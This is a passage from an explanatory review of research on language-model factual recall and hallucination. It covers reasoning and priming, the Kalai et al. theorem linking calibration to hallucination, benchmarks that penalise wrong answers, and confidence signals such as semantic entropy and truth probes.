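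Elsewhere in the study, Gemini scored 27.9% and 56.9% with its own thinking, so the filler seems to provide most of the gain on a single attempt. The filler fell further short of Gemini's own thinking when the researchers counted success over many attempts. On SimpleQA Verified, results improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

The content of the thinking also helps, because related facts can prime the answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had stated while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer or repeated the question, and gave the rest back to the model with thinking switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length.

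For example, when the researchers asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also named Birendra with thinking off when it was given the first nine kings. When filler of the same length replaced that list, it named the seventh king.

Priming may work the way the passages in WikiProfile do, by surrounding the question with text similar to where the model learned the fact. It may also help with reversed questions. Gekhman and colleagues observed that models often list candidate answers while thinking. Once a model has written down a band's name, it can retrieve what it has stored under that name.

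### When the intermediate facts are false

The model generates these related facts itself, and some of them are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact with a version of Gemini that could search the web. On SimpleQA Verified, the model's final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the related facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

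Hard questions could produce both false intermediate facts and wrong final answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted each question's success rate in attempts with false facts against its rate in attempts without them. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 for one set of questions and 0.86 for the other. A slope of 1 would mean no effect. Attempts with a false intermediate fact were therefore less likely to succeed, even when the question's difficulty was held constant. The false fact may not always cause the wrong answer, since the researchers did not insert false facts themselves, and an attempt that had already gone wrong might produce both mistakes.

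Choosing only attempts in which all the intermediate facts were true would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This is an estimate of the benefit of better thinking, but the method is hard to use as a remedy because the checker relied on web search, and a system with web search could look up the answer directly.

### Training a model to recall

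Developers can also train models to recall facts better. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (February 2026), Ma and Hewitt first tried adding the instruction "think step-by-step" to the prompt. This raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, from 60.1% to 61.2% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It slightly lowered mathematics scores in three of the four models they tested. Ma and Hewitt infer that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had not taught the models to think as well as they could when recalling facts.

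They then applied reinforcement learning to GPT-OSS-20B with TriviaQA questions, rewarding correct final answers regardless of the thinking that led to them. Its score on questions held back from training rose to 70.0%, compared with 63.8% when the model was instead trained to imitate its own successful attempts. Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. On Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches, the score rose from 30.7% to 34.9%.

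Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in the thinking itself. Its average length grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often just reached the right answer sooner. On SimpleQA, a harder test of factual knowledge, the score rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant. A model of this size has probably never stored many of the facts SimpleQA tests, so better recall cannot produce them.

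## Does learning from text statistics make false answers unavoidable?

Better recall can't help a model with a fact missing from its training text. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

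In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, prove that pretraining produces some hallucinations (plausible, confidently stated falsehoods) even if every sentence in the training text is true. They then argue that these errors survive post-training because developers score models in a way that rewards guessing. The later *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls hallucination an unintended outcome of training and evaluation "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". The theorem doesn't prove that language models must always hallucinate, though people often cite it as if it did.

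### Sorting true statements from false ones

The proof compares two tasks. One is to generate true statements. The other is to sort a list of statements into valid ones and errors, when half of the list comes from the training distribution and half consists of false statements picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting, because it gives every statement a probability. A simple program can then label a statement valid if its probability is above some threshold, and an error if it is not. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that sorts badly must also generate errors:

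$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is the set of valid statements, $\mathcal E$ is the set of plausible but false ones, and vertical bars denote the size of a set. The term err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false. The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("iiv" for "is it valid") is the share of the list that the program sorts wrongly when the threshold is $1/|\mathcal E|$. The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to all statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

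Suppose the training distribution consists only of birthday statements about 1,000 people, all equally common, in a year of 365 days. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The training text is a finite sample that includes the birthdays of only 800 people. The model learns these perfectly. It mentions the other 200 people as often as anyone else, but gives them every date with equal probability.

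Each statement about one of the 200 people then has a probability of 1 in 365,000, just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000. The program therefore labels all of these statements errors, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 make up 20% of the valid half of the list, so the program sorts 10% of the whole list wrongly. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate is twice that figure, or 20%, minus two corrections. The first, $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$, is 1/364, or about 0.3%. The second is zero, because the statements about the 800 known people have a total probability of 80% both in the model and in the training distribution. The error rate must therefore be at least 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, since a random date is occasionally right.

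The general proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. A false statement above the threshold makes up $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the list, and the model generates it with a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal E|$, at least twice as much. Below the threshold, the program's mistakes are true statements that it rejects. If the model is calibrated, it generates statements below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training distribution. True statements can account for only a little of this probability, at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ in total, because the model generates each one with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, so false statements must account for the rest.

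### Why pretraining favours calibration

Kalai and colleagues compare calibration to weather forecasting. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on many days is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of them. Calibration does not require much skill, since someone who always announces the long-run average is also calibrated. Similarly, a model that gave every statement the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero but generate mostly nonsense.

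Pretraining makes $\delta$ small because the model can lower its loss whenever there is a gap. Suppose a model assigns a total probability of 90% to the statements above the threshold, but they make up only 80% of the text. Scaling their probabilities down slightly and the others up would lower the average loss. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the loss under this rescaling. If the network is flexible enough to rescale its probabilities this way, and training has reached a point where no small change lowers the loss, $\delta$ must be near zero.

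A model can avoid all errors if it isn't calibrated. For example, it could always output "I don't know", or only recite sentences from error-free training text. In the birthday example, a model could state the 800 birthdays it has learned and say "I don't know" the remaining 20% of the time. Its statements above the threshold would then have a total probability of 100%, compared with 80% in the training distribution. This makes $\delta$ 20%, and the theorem no longer requires any errors. But the model would give a probability of zero to 200 true statements, and the loss for a statement with probability zero is infinite. Pretraining therefore discourages this caution, even though a user would want it.

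### Facts that appear once

Nobody can list the birthdays that are missing from real text. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala (2024) used the facts that appear exactly once to estimate the missing share, with a method Alan Turing devised for estimating the probability of things not yet observed.

Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Adolphe Adam's three times, and two other people's once each. If someone removes one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that its subject no longer appears in the text. Turing's estimate is that the next birthday mention has about the same chance of being about someone new. A calibrated base model will state birthdays for new people at this rate, and it has nothing to base the dates on.

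In the best-known example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The share of facts that appear once is only used to estimate the error rate. The model may state those facts correctly, and the expected errors concern people whose birthdays it has never seen.

Kalai and Vempala's result did not cover questions or abstention. The newer version does, and the *Nature* paper gives the correction terms. For facts with no pattern behind them, with a probability of at least 99%,

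$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them whose question gets an answer only once in the training data, and $\mathcal E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$ (364 for a birthday). The third term makes a large difference unless there is a lot of data. With sr at 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is 7.7% for a million examples, 18.0% for 100 million and 19.3% for 10 billion. With only 10,000 examples, the formula guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated method exists whose error rate is hardly above sr, so the bound cannot be much higher. They report that experiments by Miao and Kearns, published in 2026, largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination, calibration and the share of facts that appear once.

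The error rate also depends on which questions people ask. The theorem assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training data, an assumption Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic. Users should see more errors than the formula suggests if they ask mostly about obscure people, and fewer if they ask mostly about famous people like Einstein.

### How far the theorem reaches

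Kalai and colleagues derive this result for density estimation in general, meaning any method that fits a probability distribution to data, so it does not depend on next-token prediction. They say that, leaving computation aside, producing text one word at a time matters no more than the fact that people speak one word at a time. The same argument applies to the masked diffusion models that Park and Jo studied, which fill in blanks in any order, to the extent that their training fits them to the distribution of text. These errors therefore come from fitting the distribution, whether or not a model does so by predicting the next token.

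The theorem also doesn't imply that errors are equally likely everywhere. Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns they can learn from other examples. They also rarely get a country's capital wrong, because it appears many times in the training text. When no fact appears exactly once, sr is zero and the formula sets no minimum error rate.

This explanation doesn't cover some common hallucinations. Language models have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications appear in several places, such as the journal, the researcher's website and other reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Another possible cause is the gap Calderon and colleagues found between what models encode and what they can recall. The theorem sets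 a minimum that holds even for a learner with perfect memory and recall, which real models lack.

Errors that come from a poor model can disappear when the model improves. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because it uses only the words "out of". If the choices are "her mind" and "his mind" and the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. A transformer avoids this problem because it can use the whole sentence. Counting the letters in a word is a more recent example. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although the question requires no obscure knowledge.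 Models receive text as tokens rather than letters, which makes letters harder to count.

Adding more "I don't know" responses to the training text would not by itself stop a model from giving false answers. A calibrated base model abstains about as often as the writers of its training text do. Where a writer would have given an answer, the model tends to give one too, whether or not it has the information.

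This reasoning applies only to base models. Post-training does not have to preserve calibration to the training text, and Kalai and colleagues expect a well-behaved assistant to lose this calibration. Saying "I don't know" far more often than people do in writing makes an assistant badly calibrated in the sense of $\delta$ but also more reliable.

### Two other impossibility results

Two other lines of theory seem to imply that hallucination is inevitable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) studied one of them, a trade-off between validity and breadth. As Kalai and colleagues summarise this work, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

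Suppose a program is given the numbers 4, 8, 12 and 20 and has to produce more numbers from the same source, which might contain all even numbers or only multiples of four. If the program sticks to multiples of four, it will never be wrong, but it may miss half of the valid numbers. If it produces all even numbers, it will miss nothing but may be wrong half the time. A 6 among the examples would show that the source contains all even numbers, but if the source contains only multiples of four, no finite list of examples can prove it.

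The trade-off between breadth and validity matters most when a system is supposed to produce every valid output, such as every possible protein of some type. A person who asks for a date of birth doesn't need that breadth. An assistant can give it up and avoid false answers by stating only the dates it has learned and declining to give others, though this makes it less useful.

The other argument, from the theory of computation, is Xu and colleagues' 2024 claim that no computable language model can answer every question without hallucinating. They use diagonalization, a technique from 19th-century set theory. They list all the models under consideration and all possible questions, then define the "correct" answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model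 on the list is then wrong at least once.

This is sound mathematics, but it has little to do with text statistics. The same construction works against any list of computer programs, including programs that look up answers in a database. The argument defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models, so it gives no estimate of how often a model will be wrong about composers or capitals. It also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, whereas users would usually distinguish between declining to answer and making something up.

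### When guessing pays

If a model can abstain, post-training could teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues note that several post-training methods reduce hallucination, although training on new facts can eventually increase it. They compare the models that still guess to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so that even a student who has no idea should guess.

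Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-L$ for an error. If a model's answer has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected score is

$$q-(1-q)L$$

This is above zero when $q$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 3, the break-even point is 75%. The table shows the expected score for answers with different chances of being right.

| Penalty for an error | Break-even confidence | 10% chance | 60% chance | 80% chance | 95% chance |
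|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

When a benchmark scores only accuracy, guessing a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little. WildBench rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6, and one that does not help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4. "I don't know" would probably fall in the lower range.

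Accuracy can be misleading because it treats declining to answer the same as answering wrongly. On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of them. If a correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 1 point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2.

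The ranking reversed when the researchers told both models that there was no penalty for wrong answers and that they should guess. GPT-5-mini then scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, which raised its share of right answers by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers by about 56 points. Only about one in eleven of its additional answers was right, which suggests that it had mostly been declining questions it would have answered wrongly.

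### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which the question states how the test scores errors and abstentions. A model can then guess when guessing is harmless and decline when it is not. To see how this changes the incentives, they tested whether a simple method of reducing hallucination would look like an improvement under each kind of scoring. In this method, the model answers a question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

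They ran this on SimpleQA with four models in February 2026. When the question did not mention scoring, the reported scores imply the following results, as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Right, single answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
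| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers in three of the models and a third in Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four.

With an open rubric, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero, where accuracy rose by one or two points. The comparison at zero slightly favors the method, because the researchers changed its last step so that the model picked the better of the two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining.

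Stating the penalty also changed the models' behavior without the check. With a penalty of 1, including it in the question raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. With an instruction to guess, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it could correctly answer some of the questions it had declined to answer.

But the models adjusted far too little. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. To follow the rule in the table, a model needs a reasonable estimate of its own chance of being right, and changing the scoring does not by itself provide one.

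The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful remedy, but weaker evidence about why existing models hallucinate, because the researchers did not train any model under different scoring rules. Benchmarks affect a model indirectly, through the developers who choose its training data, rewards and final version. A company can penalise errors in training whatever public leaderboards reward, so leaderboards cannot be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions, and that the paper's three categories of right, wrong and abstaining leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

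### What current models do without search

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called *AA-Omniscience* that penalises wrong answers (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its 6,000 questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Models answer from their weights alone, with no web search. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. The overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it can range from −100 to 100.

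The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis had measured, at 57%. For a model with that accuracy, a hallucination rate of 86% means that it answered wrongly on 86% of the 43% of questions it did not get right, or about 37% of all questions. It does not mean that 86% of its answers are false. A model that attempted every question and got 95% right would have a hallucination rate of 100% if none of its other answers were partly right.

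A low rate can also be misleading. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that knows very little can achieve this by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong. The rate measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy.

When the benchmark began in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first with a score slightly above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with a score of 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 67%.

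Hallucination rates already differed widely between companies in that first round. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was below 30%, less than a third of the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three developers faced the same public benchmarks, so much of the difference must come from something else, presumably their choices in post-training.

Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a harder version in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions. The company removed old questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 was again the most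 accurate, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and overall score imply that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's results imply about 59% right answers and 5% wrong ones, with about 37% declined or partly right. Claude Fable 5.1 would rank higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 3 points per error instead of 1, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2.

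Gemini 4 Carbon therefore answers most of these difficult questions correctly and rarely gives a false answer to the others. This is hard to reconcile with the popular argument that a system trained on text statistics must make up an answer whenever it doesn't know one. However, the model leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer, and a 5% error rate is still too high for many uses.

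The incentives have begun to change as well. Kalai and colleagues worried that hallucination tests would remain outside the main leaderboards. Artificial Analysis now includes this one in its general intelligence index, where accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Despite accuracy's greater weight, not every guess is worthwhile, because the hallucination rate is calculated over fewer questions and rises quickly with each error. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, an extra guess raises the index on average only if it has a better than 58% chance of being right.

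### Answers that change from day to day

A benchmark that asks each question once cannot show whether a chatbot would give the same answer tomorrow. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and published its first results in October 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff manually assessed repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested public issues such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

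The results were mixed. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and on some of the more sensitive topics, none repeated the central piece of misinformation. They were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how common such failures are across everything people ask.

If a chatbot answers a question wrongly one day and correctly the next, it is unlikely to be missing the fact, since it has produced the right answer at least once. Sampling could explain the change if the model gives both answers similar probabilities, as BERT did for Rome and Florence. A commercial chatbot may also have searched the web and found different pages, or the company may have changed the model overnight. As with the invented birthday, the user can't tell from a single confident answer whether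 the next one will differ.

Other errors that Full Fact found were more systematic. Some answers relied on outdated policies or figures. Several chatbots gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Counting facts that appear only once would not predict these mistakes. Thousands of pages may repeat an old rule while only a few mention its replacement, so a model can learn the old rule thoroughly and state it with confidence after it has changed.

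## Can one tell whether a model knows the answer it gives?

A chatbot that has learned an outdated rule states it as fluently as a current one, so its user needs some signal besides the answer. Researchers have looked for this signal in the model's stated confidence, in how much its answers vary across repeats of the same question, and in its activations.

Researchers judge confidence signals partly by calibration and partly by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of separation is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly. If it reports 50% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC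 is 0.5. If it reports 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, its AUROC is 1. A program could separate these answers with a threshold of 98.5%, but a person who saw 98% confidence in a wrong answer would be misled.

### Asking the model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of them without post-training. On questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated. Calibration worsened when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

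For open questions, the researchers used a score called P(True). The model writes an answer, then reads the question and the answer together and judges whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability it gives to "True". The score separated right answers from wrong ones, and it worked better when the prompt also included several of the model's other attempts.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to give another score, P(IK), for "I know", which predicts from the question alone how often the model's own answers will be right. The predictions were good for the kinds of question used in training but poorly calibrated for new kinds, such as arithmetic after training on trivia. The scores rose, as they should, when the prompt included a document that helped to answer the question. To check whether P(IK) measured only how hard a question is for any model, the researchers compared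 two models of similar ability trained on different text. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's.

Most people who use a chatbot can't see these probabilities, so they have to ask it to state its confidence as a number. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that the reply is just more generated text, because a model learns from training how people express confidence but not how often confident people are right. Small models fit this description. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

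But a model's stated confidence can depend on more than habits of speech. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also describes research on how models produce it. In one study, models computed a confidence signal while writing the answer, stored it in the activations near the answer and used it when asked how confident they were. Miao and Ungar (2026) found that the signals for calibration and stated confidence lie in unrelated directions in the activations. A model may therefore hold better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence reflects.

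Larger models can do much better. For a July 2026 benchmark, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. They used the Brier score, where lower is better:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who picks one of four options at random and always reports 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Reporting 80% for the same guesses raises the score to 0.49.

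Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, but this may partly reflect low accuracy, because the Brier score depends on both accuracy and calibration. A model that was right 70% of the time and always reported 70% confidence would be perfectly calibrated and still score 0.21. A perfectly calibrated model has an expected score of at most 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 does show severe miscalibration.

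The same arithmetic shows that the best models' confidence was informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had reported 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, which is worse than its actual score, so it must have given higher probabilities to its right answers than its wrong ones.

For one group of questions, no model could know the answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models usually reported about 25% confidence on these, although their guesses were right more often than that. Only 50 of the 200 questions tested recall of a text, and several models refused to answer many of those, citing copyright. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about self-assessment in general than about confidence in facts.

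### Ten answers to one question

Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives information that doesn't depend on the model's description of itself. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method based on the meanings of the repeated answers. It targets arbitrary errors, meaning those where another random draw could produce a different answer. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

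The method first samples several answers, usually ten, at temperature 1. A language model then compares the answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers go together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. If $P(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, the semantic entropy is

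$$\text{SE}=-\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c)$$

The standard version calculates $P(c)$ from the token probabilities. When a company does not disclose them, the share of answers in each group works about as well. The table uses these shares.

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 × 0.32 | 1.61 |

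Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of meanings, which is 1 for the first row, 2.2 for the second and 5 for the third. Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers would have an entropy of 2.30 even if they all meant the same thing.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. A classifier trained on the models' activations scored 0.687 and did worse on kinds of question missing from its training. Semantic entropy needs no such training, but it requires ten answers to each question and many comparisons between them.

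An AUROC of 0.79 means that, given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the method rates the wrong one as more certain about one time in five. Some of these mistakes come from how the method groups answers. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and treated the model as uncertain. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) replaces the strict groups with partial membership to make the method less sensitive to decisions about which answers belong together.

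### When the wrong answer repeats

If all ten answers are the same, the semantic entropy is zero, whether they are right or wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that this happens because the entropy compares an answer only with other answers the model might give. Farquhar and colleagues stated from the start that their method doesn't cover errors a model makes consistently.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that such errors, with all ten outputs identical, made up about 12% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. It proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain. Rewording the question can also bring out variation. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under some rewording from those that persist under every rewording.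 It calls the persistent errors "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for the arbitrary ones.

A model can be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had repeatedly answered correctly, then placed a short text before each one, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The model now got some of the questions wrong, and the researchers measured its certainty in those answers using token probabilities and semantic entropy. They set the threshold for "certain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above it.

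These errors were partly systematic. For Llama on trivia questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for random selections of errors. But one of the introductions described a weak student named Bob who only had to pass a test and should guess when unsure, so a model that answers wrongly there may be continuing the story accurately. The child's request gives the model no such reason to answer wrongly, so errors under it are better evidence.

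### Reading truth from activations

When a model repeats an error, its activations might still differ from those behind a right answer. The simplest tool for checking is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation vector $a$ by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{true}\mid a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

Suppose the vectors have two numbers, with $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0$. A statement with activations (1, 0.5) gets a sum of 1.5 and a probability of 82%. One with activations (0, 1) gets a sum of −1 and a probability of 27%. Researchers train the probe on statements they have labelled true or false, usually using the activations at the last token, without changing the language model's weights. If the probe works on new statements, $w$ is a candidate for a "truth direction", along which the activations of true and false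 statements separate.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a reason to expect a next-token predictor to contain information about whether a statement is true. This information can help it predict the text that follows. After the sentence "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to turn to other planets.

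They also explained why a model might register an error and still write it. In one of their examples, a model has to name the country that the town of Tiztoutine is in. It starts with "the republic of", a common phrase in such sentences. The town is in Morocco, a kingdom, so the model can no longer finish the sentence correctly, and it writes "Niger".

To test the idea, Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. For OPT-6.7b, a Meta model, activations from the best layer gave 71% accuracy, compared with about 54% when the model was shown a few labelled examples and asked directly.

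Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to identify true statements without labelled examples. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 100%, without assigning 50% to both. Azaria and Mitchell report that it improves on simply asking the model by about 4%, compared with nearly 20% for their own method. Marks and Tegmark then used linear probes on simple factual statements. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes their results as compelling evidence that models represent truth along a direction.

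### What a probe might be measuring instead

A probe is itself a trained model, so it might learn the task instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this in research on grammar. They trained probes on a real task, such as labelling nouns and verbs, and on a control task in which each word had a random label. The activations cannot contain these made-up labels, so a probe can succeed on the control task only by memorising them. They called a probe selective if it did well on the real task and badly on the control. A probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 92% on the control is weaker evidence than one with 95% and 70%. Complex probes were especially good at memorising labels, which is one reason to prefer linear ones.

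Testing a truth probe on a new topic guards against memorised labels, but the probe may still have learned something that is only correlated with truth. One of Azaria and Mitchell's false statements is "Rome is the name of a country". People are also unlikely to write this sentence, so a probe could separate such statements from true ones by how plausible they sound. Azaria and Mitchell compared their probe with sentence probabilities. On OPT, choosing the more probable of "It is true that…" and "It is false that…" was right only 56% of the time, so their probe was using more than this measure of plausibility.

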